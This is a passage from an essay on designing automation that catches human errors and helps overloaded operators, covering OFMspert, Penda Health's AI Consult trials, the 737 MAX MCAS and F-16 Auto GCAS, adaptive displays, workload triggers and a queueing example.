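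| Interlock | The pump will not start until a pharmacist releases the order | The patient waits |
| Limit on the input | The pump accepts no rate above a maximum | A patient who needs more cannot get it |
| Automatic correction | The computer lowers the dose | The patient gets a wrong dose although the doctor ordered the right one |

The more forceful means depend less on the doctor's cooperation, but they also do more harm when the computer is wrong.

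Feedback is often enough for people to correct their own errors. Bainbridge cites a simulator study by Ruffell-Smith, in which people controlling something by hand often saw the results within a few seconds and corrected their mistakes. Automatic equipment can remove this feedback. A pilot who types the wrong altitude into an autopilot may notice nothing until the aircraft fails to level off. Bainbridge suggests designing systems to restore the missing feedback. She also mentions displays that help operators resume an interrupted task, and Rouse's idea of tracking operators' eye movements to check that they are not staring at one instrument.

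Feedback is useful only while the person can still do something about the error. Jambon (1998), in *Taxonomy for Human Error and System Fault Recovery from the Engineering Perspective*, complains that designers usually try to prevent errors and neglect ways of recovering from them. In a text editor, the user can still undo a typing error later. In an aircraft, the crew has fewer options as time passes. A crew that has forgotten to lower the landing gear can lower it if they notice within a few minutes. A little later they are too low to do that, and have to abandon the approach and go round again. Once the aircraft is on the runway, no recovery is possible.

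A designer could therefore make the response more forceful as time runs out, starting with a light on the panel and ending with an alarm that the crew cannot miss. Jambon also points out that a "stop" command may not restore the earlier state. For example, a printer may already have printed some pages. Similarly, stopping a heparin pump doesn't remove the drug already in the patient's blood.

### Checking effects instead of steps

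Bainbridge recommended checking the effects of people's actions, unless they must follow a specific sequence, because checking each step assumes that they will use a particular strategy.

An experiment with a simulated cooling plant shows how such an assumption can go wrong. In *Design of a human-error-tolerant interface using fuzzy logic*, Beka Be Nguema, Kolski and colleagues (2000) asked students to cool hot water to between 20 and 30°C. The students could change the flow of cold water or switch four heat exchangers on and off. Nearly all of them adjusted the flow first and used the exchangers as needed. The best performer switched exchangers on or off whenever the temperature was out of range, and adjusted the flow only once it was back in range. The researchers later copied this strategy.

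A sequence check based on the usual method would have required a change of flow before any change of exchangers, so it would have rejected the best performer's first move as an error. A check on the temperature of the outgoing water would have accepted both strategies.

The researchers built their interface around the temperature. If the operator did not correct it within 13 seconds, the computer took control, applied the best student's strategy, and returned control once the process was no longer critical. Operators could prevent this by selecting a strictly manual mode.

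The computer could wait because an adjustment counted as a failure only after 20 seconds, and the computer needed about three seconds. But the students had taken 12 seconds on average, so a 13-second trigger would probably have interrupted some people who were about to succeed.

Five specialists in human-machine systems tried the interface while also sorting shapes on the screen. Each had to make 20 temperature adjustments. One gave the computer complete control and went from three successes to 20. Two others improved by two successes each. The remaining two did slightly worse, one after choosing the strictly manual mode and the other after asking for advice only near the end. Some complained that the advice took too long to read under time pressure. Because only five people took part and they used the system in different ways, the test shows little more than that the controller worked when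 people gave it control.

Checking an action's effects is unsuitable when they appear too late or are irreversible. A nurse has to confirm a patient's identity before starting a blood transfusion, because a reaction would reveal the error only after the patient had received the wrong blood. Bainbridge made an exception for fixed sequences like this one.

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes that would have revealed it. If a valve leaks and a computer compensates by cooling the water more, the operator still sees a normal temperature. The computer should therefore also report when it is cooling the water more than usual.

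### Inferring what an operator is trying to do

Checking effects is a poor way to catch something a person has forgotten, at least until the consequences appear. To detect an omission, the computer needs some information about what the person should be doing.

OFMspert, a program for a simulated NASA satellite control room, derives its expectations from a model of the operator's job. Mitchell (1990), in *Operator Function Modeling*, describes how it was built and tested. Operators in the simulation monitored data from satellites, replaced failed equipment and arranged connections for unscheduled requests. The model divides each of these functions into subfunctions, tasks and single actions, and lists the events that start or end them.

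When a component fails, OFMspert works as follows:

1. It looks up what the model expects after such a failure and posts those activities in a shared workspace, known in artificial intelligence as a blackboard. The operator should now be looking for a replacement and installing it.
2. The operator does something, such as requesting the schedule of a spare component. OFMspert posts this action and links it to every current task that it might serve. If it fits two tasks, both links remain.
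3. If an action fits no task, OFMspert puts it on a list of problems. It goes back to the list later, in case another action or event explains what the operator was doing.
4. When an event ends an activity, OFMspert assesses how well the operator's actions supported it.
5. It then removes the finished activity, but keeps any action that might still serve another task.

The second and third steps allow for the possibility that an unexplained action is correct. A program that treated every such action as an error would raise a false alarm whenever the operator looked ahead or worked in an unusual order. With these steps, though, a real error may stay on the list for some time.

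Two experiments tested whether OFMspert interpreted actions correctly. In the first, an expert studied 30 hours of records from ten operators and decided what each action had been for. In the second, two operators explained their actions aloud as they worked. Some of the results:

| Operator's action | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up equipment for a satellite | 100% | 100% |
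| Disconnecting it afterwards | 100% | 97% |
| Replacing a component | 95% | 75% |
| Looking up an equipment schedule | 90% | 22% |
| Looking up pending requests | 33% | 17% |

OFMspert did well on commands that change the system, where the purpose is usually obvious, but much worse on requests for information. Mitchell attributes many of the mismatches to the fact that the model did not include planning and browsing. For example, an operator might look up a schedule to prepare for a satellite due in ten minutes, and OFMspert would link the request to a current fault.

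In the row on equipment schedules, the expert agreed with OFMspert 90% of the time, but the operators' own explanations agreed with it only 22% of the time. The expert and the program may have made the same mistake, because both had information about what had happened but not about what the operator was planning. Agreement with an expert could therefore mislead anyone testing such a system. The second experiment had only two participants, so the exact figures could easily change with others.

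Both experiments measured agreement about intentions. They did not measure how many errors OFMspert would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm, which a control room would need to know before relying on it.

Mitchell's group then extended OFMspert into an assistant called ALLY. If the operator seemed to have missed a request to set up or disconnect equipment, ALLY gave one reminder and offered to do the job. If the operator declined, it did not repeat the reminder. The designers did not want to annoy an operator who might have had a reason for waiting.

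Ten air force cadets ran the simulation with ALLY and also with a human assistant. The teams with ALLY did better on two of 16 measures, and there was no significant difference on the other 14. Mitchell's group used a 10% threshold for significance, so one or two significant differences in 16 would be unsurprising even if the assistants were equally good. With only ten participants, the study could also have missed a real difference.

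One of the improvements was on a task ALLY did poorly, working out whether the equipment could support an unscheduled request. The cadets knew about this weakness and regularly checked ALLY's answers, so they gave more correct responses than they did with a human assistant. ALLY also raised false alarms about equipment and missed some real failures. Knowing where an assistant is weak seems to have helped the cadets more than general caution would have, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

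### Critiquing the person's own solution

A critiquing system asks the person for a solution first and then comments on it. In the early 1980s, Perry Miller at Yale developed a well-known example called ATTENDING. An anaesthetist described a patient and a plan for the anaesthetic, and the program wrote a few paragraphs about the plan's risks and possible alternatives.

This resembles a conversation with a colleague more than an alarm. Because the doctor must judge first, the computer has her plan and doesn't need to infer her goal from a series of clicks. If several treatments are acceptable, a good critiquing program can leave her choice alone, whereas a program that recommends the treatment it ranks highest would contradict her needlessly.

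Guerlain and colleagues tested the approach in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999). Hospital technologists had to identify antibodies in blood, a step in finding compatible blood for a transfusion. Those who had the critiquing system made fewer errors on the cases it was designed for, and did not appear to do worse on a case that its knowledge did not fully cover.

Timing is the main difficulty. A critique that arrives after the doctor has explained her plan to the patient is awkward to act on. One that arrives while she is still typing will flag as missing things she was about to enter. A system that comments on everything also makes its one important remark hard to notice.

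### The cost of false alerts

Suppose that doctors write 1,000 drug orders and 20 are wrong. A detector catches 90% of the wrong orders and also flags 5% of the correct ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Correct orders | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts (27%) are right. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are so many correct orders that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the errors. If errors were ten times rarer, only about 3.5% of alerts would be right.

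A doctor who dismisses nearly three-quarters of these alerts may therefore be doing her job well. An administrator who sees only the dismissals can't tell whether she read the alerts first.

If the hospital blocks every flagged order, it prevents 18 errors and holds up 49 correct orders. Blocking is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 49 ÷ 18, or about 2.7, times as much harm as a wrongly blocked order. This is easily true for a possible tenfold overdose of heparin, but probably not for a slightly unusual dose of a mild painkiller. The hospital can also make blocking more worthwhile by reducing the harm from a wrong block, for instance by having a pharmacist available to release orders within two minutes.

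A warning can do better than a block if the doctor can tell good alerts from bad ones. If she acts on 80% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones, she corrects about 14 errors and changes about five correct orders. The warning then does more good than harm even if a missed error is only about a third as bad as a wrongly changed order, ignoring the time the warning takes. If she acts on half of the alerts at random, she corrects nine errors and changes 24 or 25 correct orders, so a missed error must again be 2.7 times as bad as a wrongly changed order to justify the warning.

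The hospital could also make the detector stricter. Suppose a stricter setting catches 70% of the errors and flags 1% of the correct orders. It gives 14 true alerts and about ten false ones, so nearly 60% of its alerts are right. Going back to the looser setting would catch four more errors but add 39 false alerts. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does almost ten times as much harm as a false alert. The looser setting's average of 2.7 false alerts per true one doesn't show this, because it includes the 14 errors that the stricter setting catches with far fewer false alerts.

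One solution is to use both settings. The computer can interrupt the doctor for the 24 orders that the stricter setting flags, and quietly mark the rest for her to look at if she wants.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built roughly this arrangement with the supplier of its medical records system. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which uses a language model from OpenAI to comment on the clinician's notes.

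In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get comments. They used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran in the background whenever a clinician finished a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It showed one of three colours:

- **Green:** a tick, meaning no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell for moderate concerns, which the clinician could open or ignore.
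- **Red:** a pop-up for serious concerns, which the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

A red alert is a demand for confirmation. The clinician has to look at it, but can leave the decision as it is.

Much of the work went into timing and thresholds. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it uncomfortable to take them back. Early versions gave too many red alerts for gaps in a patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold, but a missing set of vital signs still triggered a red alert. Because of a bug, acknowledging one red alert set off another check, which could produce a cycle of pop-ups. The green tick was also useful, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

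Penda used GPT-4o, now an old model, partly because it was fast. When many clinicians used the system at once, it became too slow, and engineers had to bring the average response time back under three seconds.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians access to AI Consult. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which group each came from. The clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

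Getting clinicians to respond to the alerts was harder than generating them. Penda ran AI Consult invisibly for the comparison group to count the red alerts those clinicians would have seen. In the first month, problems that triggered a red alert were left unresolved only slightly less often by clinicians with access than by clinicians who saw no alerts. Penda then sent coaches, told clinicians how their rate compared with their colleagues', and praised those who did well, and the rate of unresolved problems fell substantially.

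This rate is a risky target. A clinician can lower it by treating the patient differently, but possibly also by adding a sentence to the notes, which are the model's only input. The target also rewards clinicians for agreeing with the computer, even when it is wrong. Penda had reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, which makes the target more defensible there than in an office that had never checked its alerts.

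The share of visits with AI Consult that triggered at least one red alert fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end. Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the problems that trigger alerts. They may be right, but pop-ups in about a third of visits are still a lot for a system meant to interrupt only for serious risks.

OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians also judged written records, and AI Consult prompts people to write better records. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

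A second trial measured patient outcomes directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI Consult instead (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

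The records improved again, with reviewers more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. Perhaps better decisions had benefits too small for the trial to detect, since most primary care patients recover anyway. Or the records may have improved more than the care did. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 289 of these, the clinician must have followed part of the advice, so following advice only partly may have been as much of a problem as ignoring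 it.

The 918 are not directly comparable with the 27% in the drug-order example, because advice to record a missing blood pressure can be appropriate even if the treatment was correct.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credited AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. An alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen with a stethoscope, and she heard a whoosh that the software could not have detected. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

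On the other hand, iAfrica reports that two deaths during the 2025 study might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts. If every red alert blocked the visit until a senior colleague approved it, the clinics would have to find someone to approve hundreds of visits a day, because more than a third of visits have a red alert. Before blocking visits this way, Penda would need a much narrower category of alert, perhaps for a few findings that are both dangerous and hard to dispute.

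### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down automatically, without needing anyone's approval, by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. When the nose was already high, the engine housings produced extra lift, so pulling the nose higher took less force than the rules required. If the nose rises too far, an aircraft can stall, meaning that its wings lose lift.

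MCAS corrected aircraft handling that might otherwise have led a pilot into an error. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. According to a 2020 US House committee report, Boeing first designed it for high-speed manoeuvres, where it activated only when both the g-force and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were high. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it dropped the g-force condition and let the system move the stabiliser much further, up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

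The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. The pilot could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. Pulling back on the column, which had stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

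Most pilots did not know MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of the flight crew manual's description of the aircraft's systems, with the regulator's agreement. Boeing expected pilots to treat a malfunction as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they already had a procedure for, and to turn off the electric trim with two switches between their seats.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to Indonesia's accident report, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not counter it enough. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The night before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, turned off the electric trim and completed the flight.

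Boeing then sent airlines a bulletin about the fault and the switches. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew did turn off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. The trim came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopian and American investigators disagreed about how much the crew's actions contributed to the crash.

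The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX had tested how pilots reacted to an unexpected stabiliser movement without any other alarms. In both accidents, a faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had to work out the cause from several contradictory alarms.

Boeing's redesign, which the US regulator approved in November 2020, compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS also activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column.

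### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, also takes the controls from a pilot. The US Air Force introduced it on F-16 fighters in 2014. Warnings had not been enough, because some pilots about to hit the ground were disoriented, absorbed in a target, or unconscious from a hard turn.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which a recovery will work, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can stop the manoeuvre by holding down a paddle switch on the control stick.

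The designers of the F-16's collision avoidance system gave themselves three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the way of the mission, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because F-16 pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and they would have turned the system off if it had interrupted them.

Auto GCAS therefore waits until a conscious, attentive pilot would already have pulled up. By then, the lack of a response is strong evidence that something is wrong, whatever the pilot intended. The system doesn't need a model of the pilot's goals like the one OFMspert uses, because almost no goal is compatible with flying into a mountain.

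In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground at supersonic speed. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up before the student was fully back in control. By 2019, its developers credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, and later counts are higher. These counts come from people with an interest in the system and leave out needless activations, but the Arizona recovery is hard to explain without Auto GCAS.

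### When the computer may act by itself

MCAS and Auto GCAS both acted on the controls within seconds, so speed and force alone don't explain why MCAS caused two crashes and Auto GCAS prevented several.

Part of the problem with MCAS was that airline pilots hardly ever raise the nose far enough to need it. If a sensor fails even once in many thousands of flights, false activations can easily outnumber genuine ones. A correction for a very rare error needs a trigger that is wrong even more rarely, and a single sensor was not reliable enough for that. Comparing two sensors makes a false activation much less likely, because both would have to fail in a similar way at the same time.

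The two systems also handled the pilot's response differently. The Lion Air captain's repeated efforts to raise the nose were evidence that the correction was wrong, but MCAS reset each time and pushed the nose down again. Auto GCAS makes one manoeuvre and stops, and a pilot who is awake can prevent even that. In the heparin example, a pump that has lowered the dose once should call someone if the doctor restores it, rather than lower it again.

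An override also has to work in the conditions that the error creates. The switches that disabled MCAS were within reach on both flights. On the Ethiopian flight, using them left the crew with a wheel they could not turn, and on the Lion Air flight, the crew had no description of the system from which to learn why they needed the switches. In its assessment, Boeing relied on quick and correct intervention by the pilots as a safeguard, but did not test whether they could provide it under those conditions.

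AI Consult could not meet the standard that Auto GCAS sets. If it had changed treatments by itself, it would have carried out the good advice that clinicians ignored, but also the advice in those 42 alerts that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate. It works only from what the clinician has typed. There is also less need for it to act alone, because most patients in a clinic can wait while someone examines them, whereas a fighter about to hit the ground has only a few seconds.

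## Helping when the task load is high

A person can fall behind without making any mistake that a check would detect. An air traffic controller who handles every aircraft correctly but too slowly needs less work or easier work, not a warning. A computer can change what her screen shows, hold back messages until she has time for them, or do some of her tasks.

These forms of help give the computer progressively more of the job. If it picks a poor display, the operator can usually call up another. If it holds back a message, she may not know the message exists. If it takes over a task, its mistakes can affect an aircraft before she sees them.

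### Fitting the display to the operator

When screens began to replace fixed dials in control rooms, designers could show different information at different times. The simplest approach was to show only the data relevant to the current mode of operation, such as start-up or maintenance. A more ambitious one was to fit the display to how the operator was thinking.

The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour. In skill-based behaviour, a person acts almost automatically from practice. In rule-based behaviour, he applies a known rule, and in knowledge-based behaviour, he works out an answer from his understanding of the process. An operator holding a tank level steady by reflex might want a moving line on the screen. One following a shut-down rule might want a plain statement that the pressure has passed its limit, and one puzzling over an unfamiliar fault may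 find a diagram of the pipes more useful.

Bainbridge pointed out that the same person may do the same task by reflex in a predictable situation and by reasoning in an uncertain one, so a display chosen once for each operator, according to experience, would not suit both. Operators with time to spare could ask for another display, but asking adds work when they have to keep up with a running plant. Rouse therefore suggested that the computer might recognise which kind of skill the operator was using and change the display automatically.

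Bainbridge doubted that this would help. Nobody knew how much operators would be confused by changes they had not chosen. Ephrath and Young had observed that people need time to shift from monitoring to controlling even when they choose when to do it, and she assumed that they would also need time to adjust to a change of display.

She also warned that an interface ideal for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop. For example, a start-up display that leaves out the cooling circuit is less cluttered, but it won't show operators a leak in that circuit.

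Bainbridge's last doubt was about learning. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have to think about its meaning. An operator whose display is so clear that he never has to think may therefore learn little about the plant, and he will need that knowledge if the display fails. She offered this as speculation, and it depends on the task, since a clear display certainly helps people react fast.

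Her practical advice was mainly about the risk of hiding information. Information that operators cannot easily derive from other information, such as where equipment physically stands, should always be available somewhere. Operators should not have to page between screens to learn of a fault elsewhere in the plant or to gather what they need for a single decision.

### The US Navy's TADMUS display

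In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking warplane. A congressional investigation suggested that stress may have contributed, and the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. One result was a display for the two officers who decide whether a ship should fire. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display's design and an early test.

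In baseline tests with the Navy's existing displays, experienced officers mixed up the numbers of radar contacts, such as 7003 and 7033. They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and sometimes kept their first assessment of a contact whatever they learned later. An analysis of how they assessed a situation found that in 87% of the relevant exchanges they matched events to a familiar pattern, and in 12% they constructed an explanation for events that fitted no pattern.

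The new display supported both. One panel showed a contact's altitude and distance over time, and the ranges at which the contact and the ship could each fire on the other. Another showed the planned responses on a timeline. A third listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, including assumptions the officers might not have noticed, such as that an aircraft was carrying a weapon.

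The designers chose not to have the system filter the data or process it extensively, because they wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. This avoids much of the problem of hidden information that worried Bainbridge.

Eight expert teams each worked through four crowded and ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios in a simulator. They had the new display alongside their usual equipment in two scenarios and only the usual equipment in the other two. With the new display, they identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not towards the end, when the threats may have become obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they exchanged less sensor data by voice.

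The display did not change how often teams warned a contact or illuminated it with radar. Some experts argued that a well-informed commander might rightly hold back from such provocative steps. That may be true, but it makes the frequency of these steps a weak test of the display, because either an increase or a decrease could count as success.

Morrison and colleagues could not separate the effects of the individual panels. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for helping to avoid attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, the error that had prompted the programme, but these ratings were opinions rather than a count of wrongful attacks. The officers also wanted to override the computer's ranking of contacts. The designers dropped one panel, which compared contacts with templates of known threats, because the officers disliked it and did not use it as intended.

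### Displays that change with workload

Later researchers built displays that do change by themselves, though they respond to a person's workload and not to the kind of skill in use. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested one with 12 student air traffic controllers in Toulouse who were finishing their three-year training. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the electrical activity of the brain (EEG), and a program estimated workload from it. When the estimate passed a threshold set for that student, the radar screen changed in four ways:

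- it showed only critical alarms;
- it highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was calling;
- it marked a possible collision with a shrinking box instead of a blinking colour;
- it removed aircraft that were not in the student's sector and were not going to cross it.

The changes came on mostly during the difficult part of the exercise and reduced the students' workload. But the safety of removing aircraft from the screen depends on how accurately the computer predicts where they will go. A removed aircraft that strays from its route into the sector is the sort of abnormal event Bainbridge had in mind. The difficult part of each exercise lasted five minutes, which is too short to show how controllers would handle such a rare event.

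A newer system has had worse results. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on eight licensed pilots as they worked through a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. A headband used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain, and a program classified the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or about right. A language model then chose the guidance. Overloaded pilots mainly saw a ghostly hand pointing at the next control, while underloaded pilots also got more detailed speech or text.

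Pilots made about 36% fewer errors with only the checklist and an error alert than with the adaptive guidance. Wen and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have made them complacent. When the type of guidance was chosen at random, pilots made about as many errors as with the adaptive guidance, so sensing the pilot's state had no visible effect on accuracy. Wen and colleagues list shorter completion times among the benefits, but the difference was not statistically significant.

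The clearest improvement was that the pilots' working memory was "optimal" more often. This result comes from the same brain measurements that steered the guidance, so it shows that the system moved its own indicator in the intended direction, but not that the pilots worked better. The error counts suggest that they did not. With eight pilots and some unusable brain recordings, the experiment is best regarded as a feasibility test.

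People can have too much to do even when a display keeps them well informed. *FleetScape* (2026) presents a mixed-reality table on which one person supervises a fleet of inspection drones. As the fleet grew from five drones to ten and then fifteen, the supervisors' average score for noticing how the mission was progressing rose from 0.65 to 0.74 and then 0.80. Inspections per drone, however, fell slightly at ten drones and more sharply at fifteen. The supervisors apparently knew what was happening but could not direct every drone in time, so some of the work would have to wait or be done by someone else.

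### Holding back interruptions

*Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) describes the Communications Scheduler, a device Honeywell researchers built to keep less important messages from interrupting soldiers on foot when they were busy. The soldier wore an EEG cap and a heart sensor, and a computer in his backpack classified his workload as high or low. When it was high, low-priority radio messages went to a handheld screen as text. Important messages still came by radio, after a louder tone than usual.

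Eight male volunteers without military experience tested it outdoors. Each walked a familiar route while playing a platoon leader. He kept count of the civilians, enemies and friendly soldiers reported to him, ignoring reports meant for other platoons. He also kept track of three squads and ordered the right one to advance. Twice a minute, he had to solve an arithmetic problem on the handheld device. He received 8.7 messages a minute in busy trials and 3.8 in quiet ones.

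During busy trials, the volunteers kept more accurate counts and made fewer mistakes with the squads when the Scheduler was available. They also took an average of 3.8 seconds to respond to the arithmetic problems rather than 8.6, although this difference was not statistically significant. In quiet trials, the Scheduler made little difference.

The drawback appeared in three questions about the wider situation, which each volunteer answered after a busy trial and whose answers were in the low-priority messages. Volunteers got 30% right without the Scheduler and none right with it, because they had ignored the text messages. The zero score is hard to misinterpret, even though recording faults left data on these questions from only five of the eight volunteers.

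The Scheduler was meant to postpone messages, but in practice it discarded them. Postponing works only if a quiet period follows in which to catch up. During a long busy period, unread messages pile up, and some may matter. Dorneich and colleagues note that a commander needs to follow messages meant for other units to avoid firing on those units.

The computer's task was also easier in the experiment than it would be in the field, because the designer of the exercise had given every message a priority in advance. In a real operation, the importance of a message can depend on what happens ten minutes later. Limiting how long a message may wait would reduce the risk of holding back one that turns out to be important, but it would cause some interruptions.

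### When should the computer take over?

A computer that helps only when a person is busy needs a rule for when to start. It would not need one if it did the same tasks all the time, at a fixed level of automation, but the person would then get help even when the workload was low, and would lose practice. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, discussed four kinds of trigger, based on critical events, measurements of workload, physiological signals and models of the pilot. They admitted that design advice still rested mostly on "armchair" analysis, because there was little evidence that such help worked.

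The number of waiting tasks and the quality of the person's work can both serve as measurements of workload. Every trigger can be wrong in its own way:

| Trigger | The computer helps when | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Something on a list happens, such as an engine failure | The crew may be coping well, or may be overloaded by something not on the list |
| Task queue | Too many tasks are waiting | A trivial task counts as much as a hard one |
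| Performance | The person becomes slow or inaccurate | The help comes late |
| Physiological signals | Brain, heart or eye measurements suggest high workload | Stress, fatigue or a loose sensor can produce similar measurements |
| Operator model | A model predicts that the person cannot do everything in time | The model misjudges what the person is planning |

In a 1979 study by Chu and Rouse, which Bainbridge describes, the computer took over decisions depending on how many tasks were waiting for the pilot. It took over once one other task was waiting if the pilot was flying by hand, and once three were waiting if the autopilot was flying. The thresholds differ because a queue of a given length is a heavier burden for someone whose hands and eyes are already busy. The rule doesn't distinguish between kinds of task, so a radio call counts as much as a fuel leak.

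Although good performance is the aim, measuring it may not show in time that people need help. They often keep their results steady by working harder, and the results may fall only when they have no effort left to add. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, gives this as the main reason for measuring the body as well as performance.

Physiological signals are hard to interpret. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) reports a workload classifier's readings for 14 people who flew five exercises of increasing difficulty. For seven people, the reading was the same at every level, high for two and low for five. For three others, it went from high to low as the exercises got harder. Only one person's readings went from low to high, as a designer would hope. Practice may explain part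 of this, since everyone flew the easiest exercise first. Even so, a trigger based on these readings would have given some people help throughout and others none.

Adding more sensors is an obvious response. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's workload. Vogl warns that several sensors can agree because the same disturbance affects them all. A sharp turn of the operator's head, for example, may disturb every sensor on it at once, and a program that treats the readings as independent will then rate its result as more certain when it should rate it as less certain.

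Vogl also separates questions that a single threshold treats as one. A change in the signals may not mean that the person is overloaded, an overloaded person may not fail, and the available help may not prevent a failure. He cites an experiment in which heart-rate triggers reassigned tasks more often than performance triggers did, with benefits that varied by task. Frequent help therefore doesn't show that a trigger works. Vogl proposes that a system should intervene only when each of these steps is justified separately, and that doing nothing should always be an option. He presents no new data, and it is still unknown whether his framework would improve results.

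Computing speed no longer prevents computers from basing their assistance on a person's workload. In 1983 Bainbridge reported Rouse's view that more sophisticated assistance would have to wait until computers could calculate workload in real time, and she guessed that technology would catch up. *One size does not fit all* describes workload estimates made from as little as 12 seconds of physiological data, and says it is "theoretically possible" to use them to trigger assistance.

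Operator models can distinguish a busy pilot from a confused one, which a queue cannot. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an assistant for US Army helicopter crews, uses such models. They share a weakness with OFMspert, which interpreted commands well but was often wrong about why an operator was looking something up. When the task load is high, such an error could lead the computer to take over the task the pilot was about to do.

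### How much a queue shrinks

Suppose requests reach a controller at random, at an average rate of 0.8 a minute. The time she needs for each also varies randomly, with an average of one minute, so she is busy 80% of the time.

It might seem that she should keep up easily, but a spare minute at ten o'clock is no use when four requests arrive together at quarter past. Under the usual mathematical assumptions about this kind of randomness, she has no requests 20% of the time, one request 16% of the time, two 12.8% of the time, and so on, each figure being 0.8 times the one before. If *r* is the share of her time that is taken up, the average number of requests with her, including the one she is working on, is

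*r* ÷ (1 − *r*) = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

A request takes five minutes on average from arrival to completion, and four of those are waiting.

If the computer takes a random quarter of the requests, 0.6 a minute are left for her. The average number of requests with her falls by more than 60%, to 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and the time to completion falls to two and a half minutes.

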